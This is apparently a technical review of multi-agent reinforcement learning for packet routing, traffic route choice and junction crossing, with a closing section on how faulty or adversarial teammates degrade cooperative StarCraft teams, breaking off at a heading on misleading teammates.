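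The usual remedy is to try other actions at random now and then, but in a network the stray packets lengthen the queues for other traffic. Boyan and Littman therefore tested a variant called "full echo", in which a router requests current estimates from all its neighbours before every decision. These requests and replies add no congestion because they travel on a separate channel. At low load, full echo was indistinguishable from shortest-path routing. At high load, it beat shortest-path routing but did worse than plain Q-routing, because most of the cross-network traffic kept switching back and forth between the upper bridge and the central one.

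The overload probably occurs because many routers respond to the same information at once. Each moves its traffic to the bridge that currently looks faster, and together they fill it. Full echo thus worsens the non-stationarity that independent learners already face. Plain Q-routing adapts too slowly to cause this kind of rush, which is an advantage under heavy load but a drawback once the load falls. Boyan and Littman knew of no algorithm that was best at every load.

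### Braess's paradox

Better information doesn't remove the conflict between routers' goals. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) shows this with a road example in which adding a link makes every driver worse off.

Six travellers can take either of two roads from one town to another. Each road has a narrow stretch, where the travel time is $10x$ when $x$ travellers use it, and a long stretch, where it is $50 + x$. The upper road begins with its narrow stretch, and the lower road ends with its narrow stretch. With three travellers on each road, everyone's total travel time is 30 + 53 = 83.

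A new link, costing $10 + x$, now connects the two narrow stretches and bypasses both long ones. A lone traveller on an empty network would save a lot by using it, paying 31 instead of 61. With six travellers, the costs develop as follows:

| | Upper road, each | Lower road, each | New link, each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody uses the link | 83 | 83 | – | 498 |
| One upper traveller switches | 82 | 93 | 81 | 524 |
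| One lower traveller also switches | 92 | 92 | 92 | 552 |

The first traveller to switch lowers their cost from 83 to 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. But the switch puts a fourth traveller on the lower road's narrow stretch, which adds 10 to the cost of each of the three already there. Their cost is now 93, and one of them can reduce it to 92 by switching too. After that, nobody can gain by changing route alone. This is a Nash equilibrium in which each traveller's cost is 92, although it would be 83 if all six ignored the link. Routers that always choose the lowest-cost path for their own packets reach the same outcome, even with perfect knowledge of current loads.

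The price of anarchy is the ratio of the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 552/498, or about 1.11.

When costs are linear in the load, the ratio can't exceed 4/3, provided that the traffic consists of very many travellers who each have a negligible effect. The proof is short. Let $f_e$ be the traffic on link $e$ at equilibrium, $g_e$ the traffic in the best arrangement, and $c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$ the cost per traveller, with $a_e$ and $b_e$ not negative. At equilibrium everyone already has the cheapest route at current costs, so moving people to the best arrangement while holding those costs fixed would save nothing:

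$$\sum_e c_e(f_e)\,f_e \;\le\; \sum_e c_e(f_e)\,g_e$$

Because $(g_e - f_e/2)^2$ is never negative, $f_e g_e \le g_e^2 + f_e^2/4$. Putting this into the right-hand side gives

$$\sum_e c_e(f_e)\,g_e \;\le\; \sum_e c_e(g_e)\,g_e + \tfrac14 \sum_e c_e(f_e)\,f_e .$$

So the equilibrium cost is at most the best cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost, and is therefore at most 4/3 of the best cost.

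Two parallel links can reach the 4/3 bound. One link always has a delay of 1, and the other has a delay of $x$, the share of the traffic that uses it. At equilibrium all traffic takes the second link and has a delay of 1, while an even split would lower the average delay to 3/4. If the second link's delay is $x^3$ instead, the ratio rises to about 1.9. Queueing delay also climbs much faster than linearly as a link approaches its capacity, so the 4/3 bound guarantees little about a busy data network.

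### One reward for every router

The obvious way to end the conflict is to give every router the same reward, based on how the whole network performs. Tao, Baxter and Weaver did this in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2001, posted online again in 2025). Whenever a packet arrived, all routers received its trip time as a penalty, and average trip times fell in several small networks. According to Peshkin and Savova in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Routing*, the training took tens of millions of trials on networks of just a few nodes.

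Peshkin and Savova used a similar method on Boyan and Littman's 36-node network. Each router splits packets for the same destination among its links according to learned probabilities, which it adjusts to raise the common reward. At low load the method was slightly worse than its rivals, because some packets always take a random link. At high load it beat Q-routing and shortest-path routing. It did at least as well as a near-optimal benchmark that recomputes shortest paths from the queue lengths at all nodes.

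Peshkin and Savova then moved one link so that both bridges started at the same node. The best policy in this network splits traffic between the bridges, and their method clearly outperformed even the benchmark, which has to pick one route per destination. Part of the method's advantage over Q-routing therefore comes from its ability to split traffic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the common reward.

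When the routers started from random policies, the network often got stuck in a local optimum with very poor performance if the learning rate was high, and learned slowly if it was low. Peshkin and Savova found no good rule for setting the rate, so they started the routers on the shortest paths instead, with 1% of packets used to explore alternatives.

Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, compared common and local rewards directly. Their routers split traffic flows over several paths, and the goal is to keep the busiest link in the network as lightly used as possible. The global reward is 1 minus the utilization of that link. The local reward uses the same formula but looks only at the router's own outgoing links, and the "basin" reward covers every link that the router's traffic can reach. Mixed rewards add the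 global reward to one of the others. An adaptive version gradually fades out the added part, so that the routers finish training on the true goal. The share of ten training runs that converged was:

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Local | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Basin | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Global + local | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Global + basin | 80% | 90% | 30% |
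| Global + local, adaptive | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Global + basin, adaptive | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The global reward did worst everywhere, although it is the only one that matches the goal exactly. In most of the runs that failed to converge with the local reward, the most or least heavily used link was just beyond the nearest learning router's own links, so that reward did not cover it. With ten runs per cell, a gap such as 30% against 50% means little, and Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. The advantage of combining a global and a nearby signal is large enough to take more seriously. However, their local reward covers everyone's traffic on a link, so the comparison is weak evidence about routers rewarded only for their own packets.

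### Difference rewards

A difference reward gives each agent the team's performance minus what the performance would have been without that agent's action:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $G$ is the team's performance, $z$ describes what all the agents do, and $z_{-i}$ is $z$ without agent $i$'s contribution. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him.

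The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount, and no agent can gain at the team's expense. In the road example, the total cost is 498 when nobody uses the new link and 393 when one upper traveller stays at home. That traveller's charge for keeping to the old road is 498 − 393 = 105. Taking the new link would raise the total cost to 524 and the charge to 131. Switching would save the traveller 2 under ordinary costs, but it would raise the charge by 26, the same as the increase in the group's total cost.

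A common reward is also aligned with the team's goal, but it makes each router's influence hard to detect among the effects of other routers' traffic. Subtracting $G(z_{-i})$ removes much of this noise, because costs on links that agent $i$ doesn't affect appear in both terms and cancel. This gives the learner a clearer signal, but difference rewards don't remove relative overgeneralization.

In networks of 5 to 18 routers, Wolpert and Tumer compared learners using approximate difference rewards with an idealized form of shortest-path routing that was given the loads on all routers. Their summary puts the cost per packet up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing, although one row of their tables shows a 41% gap (8.35 against 5.93). In a network with the same layout as the road example, at the highest load tested, the new link raised the cost from 72.0 to 87.4 with shortest-path routing,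 but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with the learners.

These learners, however, made only about half of the decisions themselves, by looking up the most similar past situation and choosing the action that had worked best. In the other half, a version that knew all the loads chose instead. Wolpert and Tumer introduced this "steering" to stand in for a better learning algorithm. Without it, the learners did worse than shortest-path routing on the largest network and about equally well on the road-shaped one. On the other two networks they needed very little of it. The experiments are good evidence that the reward works, but weaker evidence that routers could learn from it without steering.

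### Learning whose costs to share

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let the agents find suitable incentives themselves. Each agent begins with 99% of its own loss (its cost, such as travel time) and passes the remaining 1% to the others. It can change these shares as it learns. Agent $i$ then minimizes

$$\tilde f_i = \sum_j A_{ji}\, f_j ,$$

where $f_j$ is agent $j$'s original loss and $A_{ji}$ is the share of it that $j$ passes to $i$. Each agent's shares add up to 1, so the total loss stays the same.

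An agent changes its shares slightly at random and keeps the change for a trial period. If its loss has grown by the end, it moves the shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them alone. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy near the agents' current behaviour. They build on Tim Roughgarden's theory of smooth games, whose central inequality has the same form as the one that gives 4/3 above.

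D3C was tested on a Braess network with four drivers. Each commute takes 65 minutes without the shortcut and 80 minutes when selfish drivers can use it, a price of anarchy of 1.23. D3C brought the average commute close to the optimum. On 1,000 randomly generated networks with Braess's paradox, D3C drivers also had shorter commutes on average than selfish drivers.

D3C only requires the agents to broadcast their rewards, so no central body has to work out how the network would have done without a given router. But it gives up the guarantee of alignment, because the agents have to find a good mixture of rewards by trial. In a game about collecting coins, they learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then cooperated again. If the shares become equal, all the agents have the same reward again, and the credit problem returns. Gemp and colleagues tested road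 networks and small games but not packet routing.

### Deep learning routers

A Q-routing table distinguishes packets only by destination, so a router sends all packets for one destination the same way until its estimates change. *Toward Packet Routing with Fully-distributed Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives each router its own neural network, which has a memory and can take in more information. Its inputs include the destinations of the current packet and of those waiting behind it, the router's recent choices, and which neighbour has the longest queue. If the last five packets went one way, the router can send the next one another way.

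You et al. tested this on a 3 × 3 grid and on a 25-node map of AT&T's North American network, in a simulator with identical links and unlimited queues. The method delivered packets faster than Q-routing at all but the lightest loads. It also beat Backpressure, a standard method that steers packets towards shorter queues. On the larger network, the routers needed pretraining on shortest paths to learn in a reasonable time.

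*Packet Routing with Graph Attention Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Fu and Chen, 2021) uses a neural network that follows the layout of the links and learns how much weight to give each neighbouring node. On the 36-node grid and the AT&T map, this method sustained higher loads than shortest-path routing, Q-routing and an earlier deep method, but a benchmark with information about every queue performed better still. When Mai and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the load, the deep methods did better than the table-based ones at low load, so they suffer less from Q-routing's failure to return to short paths.

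These gains depend on information that also has to travel over the network. *Impact Evaluation of Control Signalling onto Distributed Learning-based Packet Routing* (Alliche, Da Silva Barros and colleagues, 2022) measured the overhead this adds in ns-3, a widely used packet-level network simulator. The simulated network had 11 nodes, and control messages shared its slow links of 500 kilobits per second with the data.

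When routers sent each other only their delay estimates, the extra traffic during training was 10% of the data volume, and they did barely better than shortest-path routing. When they sent copies of their whole neural networks, they came within 18% of an oracle that knows the topology and the average traffic, and their cost per packet was 28% below that of shortest-path routing, but the extra traffic rose to 150% of the data volume. Alliche and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to stored delay estimates going out of date as the neighbours learn, whereas a router with a recent copy of a neighbour's network can recompute them. The relative overhead would fall with faster links and rise with more routers.

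Delay is the other problem. In *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms*, Boltres, Freymuth and colleagues (2026) point out that no router can know the current state of the whole network, because reports from distant nodes take several milliseconds to arrive. When they included these delays and the neural networks' computing time in an ns-3 simulation, the earlier neural methods they tested failed. Their own method, LOGGIA, consistently beat shortest-path routing on synthetic and real network layouts. It worked best when every router gathered reports and made decisions for itself.

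LOGGIA also predicts a weight for every link and updates the forwarding tables every few milliseconds. It doesn't choose a route for each packet, since a modern router may have only a few nanoseconds per packet. A result from a simulator where communication is instant and has no overhead is therefore weak evidence that a method would work in a real network.

### Failed and lying routers

There is little evidence on how learning routers handle link failures. Boyan and Littman disconnected links during a simulation and report that Q-routing reacted quickly, but they give no figures. Peshkin and Savova say that constant exploration helps their routers notice broken links, but they give no figures either. Boltres and colleagues assume that links never fail.

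The master's thesis *Dynamic Graph Communication for Decentralised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (McClusky, 2024) tests a routing method in a simulated network whose nodes fail at random for varying lengths of time. Routers exchange messages in several rounds and use what they received in earlier rounds to decide which neighbours to contact next. The method earned 9.5% more reward with 6.4% less communication than the message-passing system it extends. This comparison shows an improvement over another learning method under failures, but it doesn't measure how much a failure reduces performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-flow Routing in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2025) cites another study of the problem, a 2024 conference paper on covert wireless routing designed to withstand node failures.

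Under the Q-routing update, a router that reports false delivery times could do more harm than one that has failed. Suppose $x$ estimates a delivery time of 11 via $y$ and 12 via a neighbour that reports accurately. Now $y$ starts to report a remaining time of 0, while queueing and transmission at $x$ take 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, $x$'s estimate for the route via $y$ falls to 7, then 5, then 4. Router $x$ passes this lower estimate to its neighbours, so they begin to send traffic towards $y$ as well. If $y$ drops the packets, the estimates do not reflect the loss, because $x$ learns from $y$'s reply and gets no confirmation of delivery. A reward based on actual deliveries would reflect the loss, but if all routers shared that reward, it would fall equally for each of them and would not identify the router responsible.

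None of the routing results above comes from a test in which a router sent false information. *Applications of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication in Network Management* (Pi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys systems in which learning agents exchange information to manage networks. Its overview lists only two kinds of communication constraint that these systems account for, noise and limited bandwidth.

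## How close do learned policies bring vehicles to coordinated traffic?

In simulation, vehicles that learn to exchange the right messages can cross a busy set of junctions with almost no collisions. Learned policies have done much worse at choosing routes across a town, where standard algorithms rarely beat the human drivers they replace, even after thousands of simulated days. The vehicles and sensors in both tasks work as designed, so any shortfall comes from the learning or from conflicting goals.

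### Crossing without collisions

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced the Traffic Junction task, in which cars follow fixed routes on a grid and either move or brake at each step. The team loses 10 points for each collision. At each step, it also loses 0.01 points per car for every step that car has already spent on the grid. An episode succeeds if no cars collide, however long they wait. The hard version has four connected junctions on an 18 × 18 grid, with up to 20 cars.

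Their method, CommNet, lets the cars learn what to tell each other. A neural network turns each car's observation into a list of numbers $h$. Before acting, car $j$ receives the average of the other cars' lists,

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{i \neq j} h_i ,$$

where $J$ is the number of cars, and combines it with its own list. The cars can repeat this exchange before they act. Nobody prescribes what the numbers mean. Training can trace a bad action back through the average to the messages that contributed to it, and adjust the networks that sent them.

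Averaging what the other cars send works for any number of cars, but it dilutes the most relevant messages. With 20 cars, the message from a car about to enter the same junction makes up only 1/19 of the average. On the hard version, CommNet raised the success rate only from 73.1% to 77.5%, or to 78.9% when each car averaged only the messages of nearby cars.

TarMAC, the method that Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019), in *TarMAC*, proposed, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Each message consists of its content $v_i$ and a signature $k_i$ that indicates whom it concerns. The receiver computes a query $q_j$ from its own situation and gives more weight to messages whose signatures match it:

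$$c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i, \qquad \alpha_{ji} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the signature. On the hard version, 84.6% of episodes succeeded with one round of messages per step, and 97.1% succeeded with two rounds, which let cars respond to what they had just received. Adding a second round helped far more than lengthening the messages. Messages whose content was a single number did almost as well as messages with 64 numbers.

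Later papers reran the task with cars that see only their own cell. The success rates on the hard version, in per cent, are:

| | Cars see beyond their own cell | No communication | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | yes | 73.1 | 78.9 | – | – |
| Singh and colleagues | no | 47.0 | 50.2 | 72.4 | – |
| Das and colleagues | yes | 74.1 | 78.9 | – | 97.1 |
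| Ding and colleagues | no | 48.1 | – | 40.5 | 89.2 |

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) introduced IC3Net in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*. It keeps CommNet's average but rewards each car individually. It can also let a car stay silent, though Singh and colleagues switched that option off for this task. In their test, IC3Net beat the team without communication by 25 points. Ding, Huang and Lu (2020) also tested it in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, where it finished almost 8 points behind the team without communication.

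Cars can learn to ignore messages, so IC3Net could have learned the silent team's policy, but training did not find it. This is plausible for a method that averages messages, because those from distant cars act as noise and their meaning keeps changing while the senders learn. Ding and colleagues also found that TarMAC improved from 89.2% to 92.2% when they removed about 37% of its communication and kept the messages that most affected the receiver's choice. Learned communication thus helps when the receiver can pick out the few relevant messages, and may hurt performance otherwise.

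However, these figures can't be used to rank methods across papers. Ding and colleagues attribute the lower scores to heavier traffic and restricted vision, but differences in training are a more likely cause of IC3Net's 32-point drop, because teams without communication scored nearly the same in their test (48.1%) as in Singh and colleagues' (47.0%). IC3Net's results also varied widely in the original test, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points over five runs. Results on the medium version are even less comparable. Teams without communication and with the same restricted vision succeeded in 3.4% of episodes in one paper and 79.2% in the other.

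Das and colleagues' figure for CommNet also matches the 2016 result to the decimal, including the margin of error, so they probably copied it instead of retraining CommNet in their own set-up. Two-round TarMAC's 18-point lead over CommNet may therefore partly reflect a different training method. Its 23-point lead over their own team without communication is better evidence.

### A few companies on a Braess network

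In route choice, vehicles can learn well and still produce poor traffic. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (Roman and Turrini, 2021) considers a few companies that each route a share of all vehicles and minimize only their own vehicles' travel time. The test network has the same layout as the six-traveller Braess example, but simpler travel times. The travel time on each narrow stretch equals the share $f$ of all traffic on it, each long stretch always takes 1, and the link takes no time.

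Suppose a company's vehicles on a narrow stretch make up a share $x$ of all traffic. Sending slightly more there costs it $f + x$ per unit, the travel time of the added vehicles plus the delay they cause to its other vehicles. The long stretch costs 1. The company is therefore content when $f + x = 1$. With $n$ equal companies, $x = f/n$, which gives

$$f = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

A single company puts half the traffic on each narrow stretch, which is optimal, and the average travel time is 1.5. As the number of companies $n$ grows, each company ignores more of the delay it causes, and the average travel time approaches 2.

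Roman and Turrini trained one, two or three companies with A3C, an actor-critic method based on neural networks, and added up the costs over 100 rounds. The lowest possible total is 150 and the highest is 200. The theory predicts about 156 for two companies and 163 for three. In a variant where travel time grows with the square of the traffic, the optimum is 123 and the predictions are 129 and 138. The learned policies came close to the predicted price of anarchy in both variants.

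The loss comes from these agents' separate goals, not from any trouble learning, and it is modest with only two or three companies. Competition wouldn't remove the loss, because a small company can route more selfishly and offer faster trips. Customers then switch to smaller companies until all companies are the same size, which is the worst case for traffic as a whole.

### Three towns and four algorithms

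That network has three routes and at most three learners. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) built *URB*, a benchmark of 29 real road networks, 28 from the region around Paris and one from Ingolstadt, Germany, each with realistic morning trips. They tested three of these networks, with 222 drivers in St. Arnoult, 523 in Provins and 1,035 in Ingolstadt.

Every driver chooses one of four routes before setting off, and the traffic simulator SUMO computes the travel times. Human drivers first spend 200 simulated days learning which route suits them. Then 40% of the vehicles become automated and train for 6,000 days, while the remaining humans stick to what they have learned. With independent Q-learning (IQL) and IPPO, a version of PPO in which every agent learns separately, each automated vehicle's reward depends on its own travel time. With MAPPO and QMIX, it depends on the group's travel time.

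There are three baselines. Automated vehicles can copy the humans, choose at random, or follow a fixed rule and take the route that would be fastest on empty roads. The main measure is mean travel time. Akman and colleagues also record changes in speed and distance, the delay that training causes, and the "win rate", the share of runs in which automated vehicles end up faster than the humans were before. The travel times of the automated vehicles, in minutes and for the best of three runs, were:

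| | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers, before automation | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Fixed rule | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| IQL | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| Random | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

QMIX was the only learning algorithm to beat the human drivers, and it did so only in St. Arnoult, in two of three runs. The fixed rule, which needs no training, beat every learning algorithm in every town. The 6,000 days of training correspond to more than 16 years of daily commuting, and QMIX needed about 150 hours of computing time for Ingolstadt. Extending its training to 20,000 days didn't help.

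The benchmark is simpler than real traffic because trips and departure times never change and vehicles cannot switch routes on the way. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and Udekwe, 2025) lists the step from simulation to real roads among the main obstacles to using such methods, along with scale and non-stationarity.

### Poor learning or conflicting goals?

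Most of the shortfall in URB looks like a failure to learn. MAPPO and QMIX give the automated vehicles a common goal, and each vehicle could have kept the route of the human it replaced. Even when Akman and colleagues automated every vehicle in St. Arnoult, leaving no humans to compete with, all four algorithms did worse than the original human drivers and the fixed rule.

The number of vehicles is part of the problem. The independent learners fell further behind in congested networks, and MAPPO got worse as the number of vehicles grew. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou et al., 2025) found that deep Q-learning shortened automated vehicles' trips by up to 5% in an easier version of the task with one-third of vehicles automated. But the number of vehicles can't be the whole explanation, since three of the four algorithms failed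 in St. Arnoult with only about 89 automated vehicles.

The automated vehicles' interests still conflict with those of other drivers, because the group reward covers only the automated vehicles. In QMIX's successful run, the automated vehicles' average travel time fell from 3.15 to 3.12 minutes, while the average over all vehicles rose to 3.20, which implies that the other drivers needed about 3.25 minutes.

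*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) separates the two causes more cleanly, using a small two-route network in which the selfish equilibrium is also the best outcome for everyone. Selfish learners still failed to reach it. With MAPPO, automated vehicles took 62.0 seconds on average and human drivers 64.4. When each automated vehicle's reward also counted its effect on the other automated vehicles, the times fell to 57.8 and 51.9 seconds. The same change improved results with Q-learning and a simpler trial-and-error method. Since selfish and shared interests already favored the same outcome, the extra term must have made that outcome easier to learn.

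The same research group has since returned to Ingolstadt and Provins. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, reward vehicle $i$ with

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta \sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(e_j - e_j^{-i}\bigr),$$

where $e_j$ is the travel time of vehicle $j$ and $e_j^{-i}$ is what it would have been without vehicle $i$ on the road. With $\beta = 0$ the vehicle is selfish. With $\beta = 1$ the formula is exactly a difference reward for total travel time, like the one that Wolpert and Tumer gave their routers.

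In Ingolstadt, with 40% of vehicles automated, selfish routing lengthened the other drivers' trips by 1.7%. The extra term reduced this increase to 1.1% and also shortened the automated vehicles' own trips. Their shorter trips are consistent with either cause, since selfish vehicles also delay each other. When $\beta$ was too large, the automated vehicles and the system as a whole became slower again.

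Unlike most vehicles in URB, these selfish learners shortened their own trips. They received an estimate of the current travel time on each route, while the vehicles in URB saw only which routes earlier vehicles had chosen. Better information may explain part of the improvement, but no experiment isolates its effect.

Computing the reward takes one extra simulation per automated vehicle per day, which comes to four million simulations for 400 vehicles over 10,000 days. Psarou and colleagues got similar results with much less computation by calculating the extra term only for the vehicles whose choices affect total travel time most.

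Side effects on other traffic also appear when language models drive. In *VehicleArena*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let nine models drive passengers through a simulated 3D city. Every model lowered the share of surrounding vehicles that reached their destination, compared with the simulator's traffic controller. In the tasks with several agents, the best model completed only 65.6% of its own trips, so poor driving, as well as conflicting goals, could explain the effect.

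### Steering with signals

Changing the reward requires control over the vehicles' programs. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) leaves the drivers selfish and changes only what they observe. The drivers are 100 to 900 Q-learners that repeatedly choose a route on the same kind of Braess network, where the average travel time is 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum. Before each round, a recommender sends every driver one of a fixed set of signals, which have no built-in meaning. Each driver estimates the value of each route separately for each signal, and so learns which route has worked best after receiving it.

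The recommender uses drivers' outdated estimates. Suppose that, for a green signal, a driver estimates a travel time of 1.6 for the upper route and 1.9 for the link, and that the link estimate dates from when nearly everyone used the link. The recommender sends green, and the driver takes the upper route. If traffic is now split evenly between the upper and lower routes, the trip takes 1.5 and the driver's estimate for the upper route improves. The link would now take only 1.0, but the driver doesn't try it and so never corrects the estimate of 1.9. For the same reason, Q-routing stayed on its detour after the load fell.

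More signals give the recommender more sets of estimates to choose from, so it is more likely to find one that favours the intended route. With 93 signals, the drivers came very close to the optimum. With three, they did about as well as drivers without any signals, who ended up between the equilibrium and the optimum. When three signals were sent at random, the drivers ended up at the equilibrium. Sending a driver the same signal every time would have no effect, because the driver would use only one set of estimates.

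The method makes strong assumptions, although it doesn't require drivers to obey. The recommender needs access to every driver's value estimates, which Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Drivers have to treat the signals as relevant, and in the experiments they gradually stop exploring. At the optimum, any driver who tried the link would cut their trip from 1.5 to 1.0, so the result lasts only while drivers believe the link is slower than it is. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that the method would fail with learners guaranteed to do as well in the long run as the best fixed choice. They also warn that the same technique could steer drivers towards goals unrelated to shorter trips.

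## How much damage can one faulty or hostile teammate do?

In StarCraft battles between equal armies, one bad member in a team of five can turn near-certain victory into near-certain defeat. Most of this damage occurs even if the unit only acts at random, and the rest occurs when it has learned to do harm. The damage is often smaller in larger teams and in tasks with no opponent to exploit mistakes.

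### One unit out of five

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier study of this question when they wrote *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used QMIX to train a team of five StarCraft units, two Stalkers and three Zealots, to fight an identical army. Then they altered only one Stalker's observations. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4. The reward stayed above zero because it also counts damage to enemy units, which a losing team still inflicts.

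In the first stage of the attack, a learning program found which of the Stalker's actions would hurt the team most over a whole battle. In the second, another program distorted the Stalker's observations so that the Stalker's unchanged policy chose those actions. The Stalker observes 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the average distortion was equivalent to shifting each by about 0.09.

Lin and colleagues also controlled the Stalker directly, for 500 battles per behaviour, to compare different kinds of bad action:

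| Behaviour of the Stalker | Average reward | Battles won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Locally worst actions | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned worst actions | 9.39 | 0% |

Deceiving the Stalker did almost as much harm as controlling it. The best deception attack reduced the team's reward by 10.62 points, and the best control attack reduced it by 10.65.

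### Why learned harm exceeds random failure

An attacker doesn't face the non-stationarity that makes teams hard to train, because the policies of a deployed team usually stay fixed. The other four units then act as part of the environment, and finding the most harmful behaviour for the fifth is an ordinary single-agent learning problem with the sign of the reward reversed:

$$\hat\pi_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\hat\pi_i} J(\hat\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

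Here $J$ is the team's expected return, $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the fixed policies of the other agents, and $\hat\pi_i$ is any policy that agent $i$ could follow. Acting at random is one such policy, so the worst case is at least as harmful as random failure. Standard learning methods can be used to search for the worst-case policy, though they may only approximate it. Lin and colleagues used deep Q-learning for this search.

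At each step, the locally worst Stalker picks the action that its own value network rates lowest. This does less harm than the learned policy because the rating assumes that the Stalker will act well from the next step on, so the worst single action need not be part of the worst plan. In replays, the locally worst Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden even after its team had lost. The learned policy also hid at first, but it approached the enemy once the team was nearly defeated and usually died while backing away. Sometimes it lured teammates along.

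The team lost 8.9 points with the random Stalker, 84% of what it lost with the learned policy. Because the win rate was so close to zero, the experiment can show little about how much more damage a learned policy does.

A milder random disturbance does less damage. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) added noise to one randomly chosen unit's observation at every step and forced one unit to act at random in 30% of steps. In a team of five, any given unit therefore acts at random in only 6% of steps. On the map that Lin and colleagues used, a QMIX team without special training still won 75.0% of battles. Three learned attacks reduced this to 53.8%, 39.2% and 3.1%. The most damaging one hides groups of teammates from each other and also changes some of their actions. These results show that well-chosen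 errors can do far more damage than random ones, but they don't measure the harm from a single hostile teammate, because the attacks can affect several units in one battle.

### Units that stop or act at random

Lee and colleagues also removed randomly selected units from the team. The table gives win rates in per cent for the ordinary QMIX team and, in the last column, for a team trained with its cooperation repeatedly disrupted.

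| Map | Units | Full team | One missing | Two missing | One missing, after disruption training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3m | 3 | 96.0 | 0.0 | – | 25.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 99.2 | 5.2 | – | 93.5 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 97.6 | 0.0 | – | 81.7 |
| 8m | 8 | 92.8 | 13.3 | – | 87.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 98.8 | 80.8 | 35.4 | 99.0 |
| MMM | 10 | 98.6 | 51.0 | 1.0 | 92.7 |

Losing a unit reduces the team's firepower and may also disrupt how the others fight. The last column helps separate these effects. On 2s3z, four units can win 81.7% of battles, so most of the ordinary team's fall to zero must come from how the remaining units behave. On 3m, even the specially trained team won only a quarter of its battles, which suggests that two marines are mostly too weak to beat three.

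Mguni and colleagues argue that one failure hurts small teams more because they have less redundancy. The table broadly fits this, but team size can't be the only factor, because teams of eight units won 13.3% of battles after losing one, while teams of nine won 80.8%.

StarCraft win rates also make faults look more severe than they would in many control tasks, because a small loss of strength can decide a battle between evenly matched armies. When Lee and colleagues reduced the starting health of every allied unit on 8m by 20%, the ordinary team's win rate fell from 92.8% to 0%, even though every unit followed its trained policy. In Level-Based Foraging, which has no enemy, the random disturbance lowered a five-agent team's success rate only from 80% to 74%.

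A fault partway through a task can be as disruptive as a unit missing from the start. In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), three agents trained with MADDPG chase a prey and complete the task in 87.2% of episodes. When one agent stops at the fifth step, the rate falls to 38.2%. In one replay, the two working agents approached the prey but then wandered in place while it escaped. The paper attributes this to the agents being unable to recognize the fault and divide the task again. Some of the drop may reflect having one fewer agent, because the comparison doesn't show how often two well-trained pursuers could have caught the prey.

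*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced each agent's action with a random one with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 on five tasks. Performance fell as the probability rose and was severely degraded at 0.4, where the paper's method no longer did significantly better than MAPPO.

Such errors add up quickly across a team. If each of five agents errs with probability 0.1, all five act as intended in 59% of steps, but at 0.4 this falls to 8%. Tests of this kind can't replace tests with one bad member, because Li and colleagues found in a large comparison of robustness and resilience that a team's robustness to disturbances of all its agents did not predict its robustness to a disturbance of one.

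### A teammate that misleads the others

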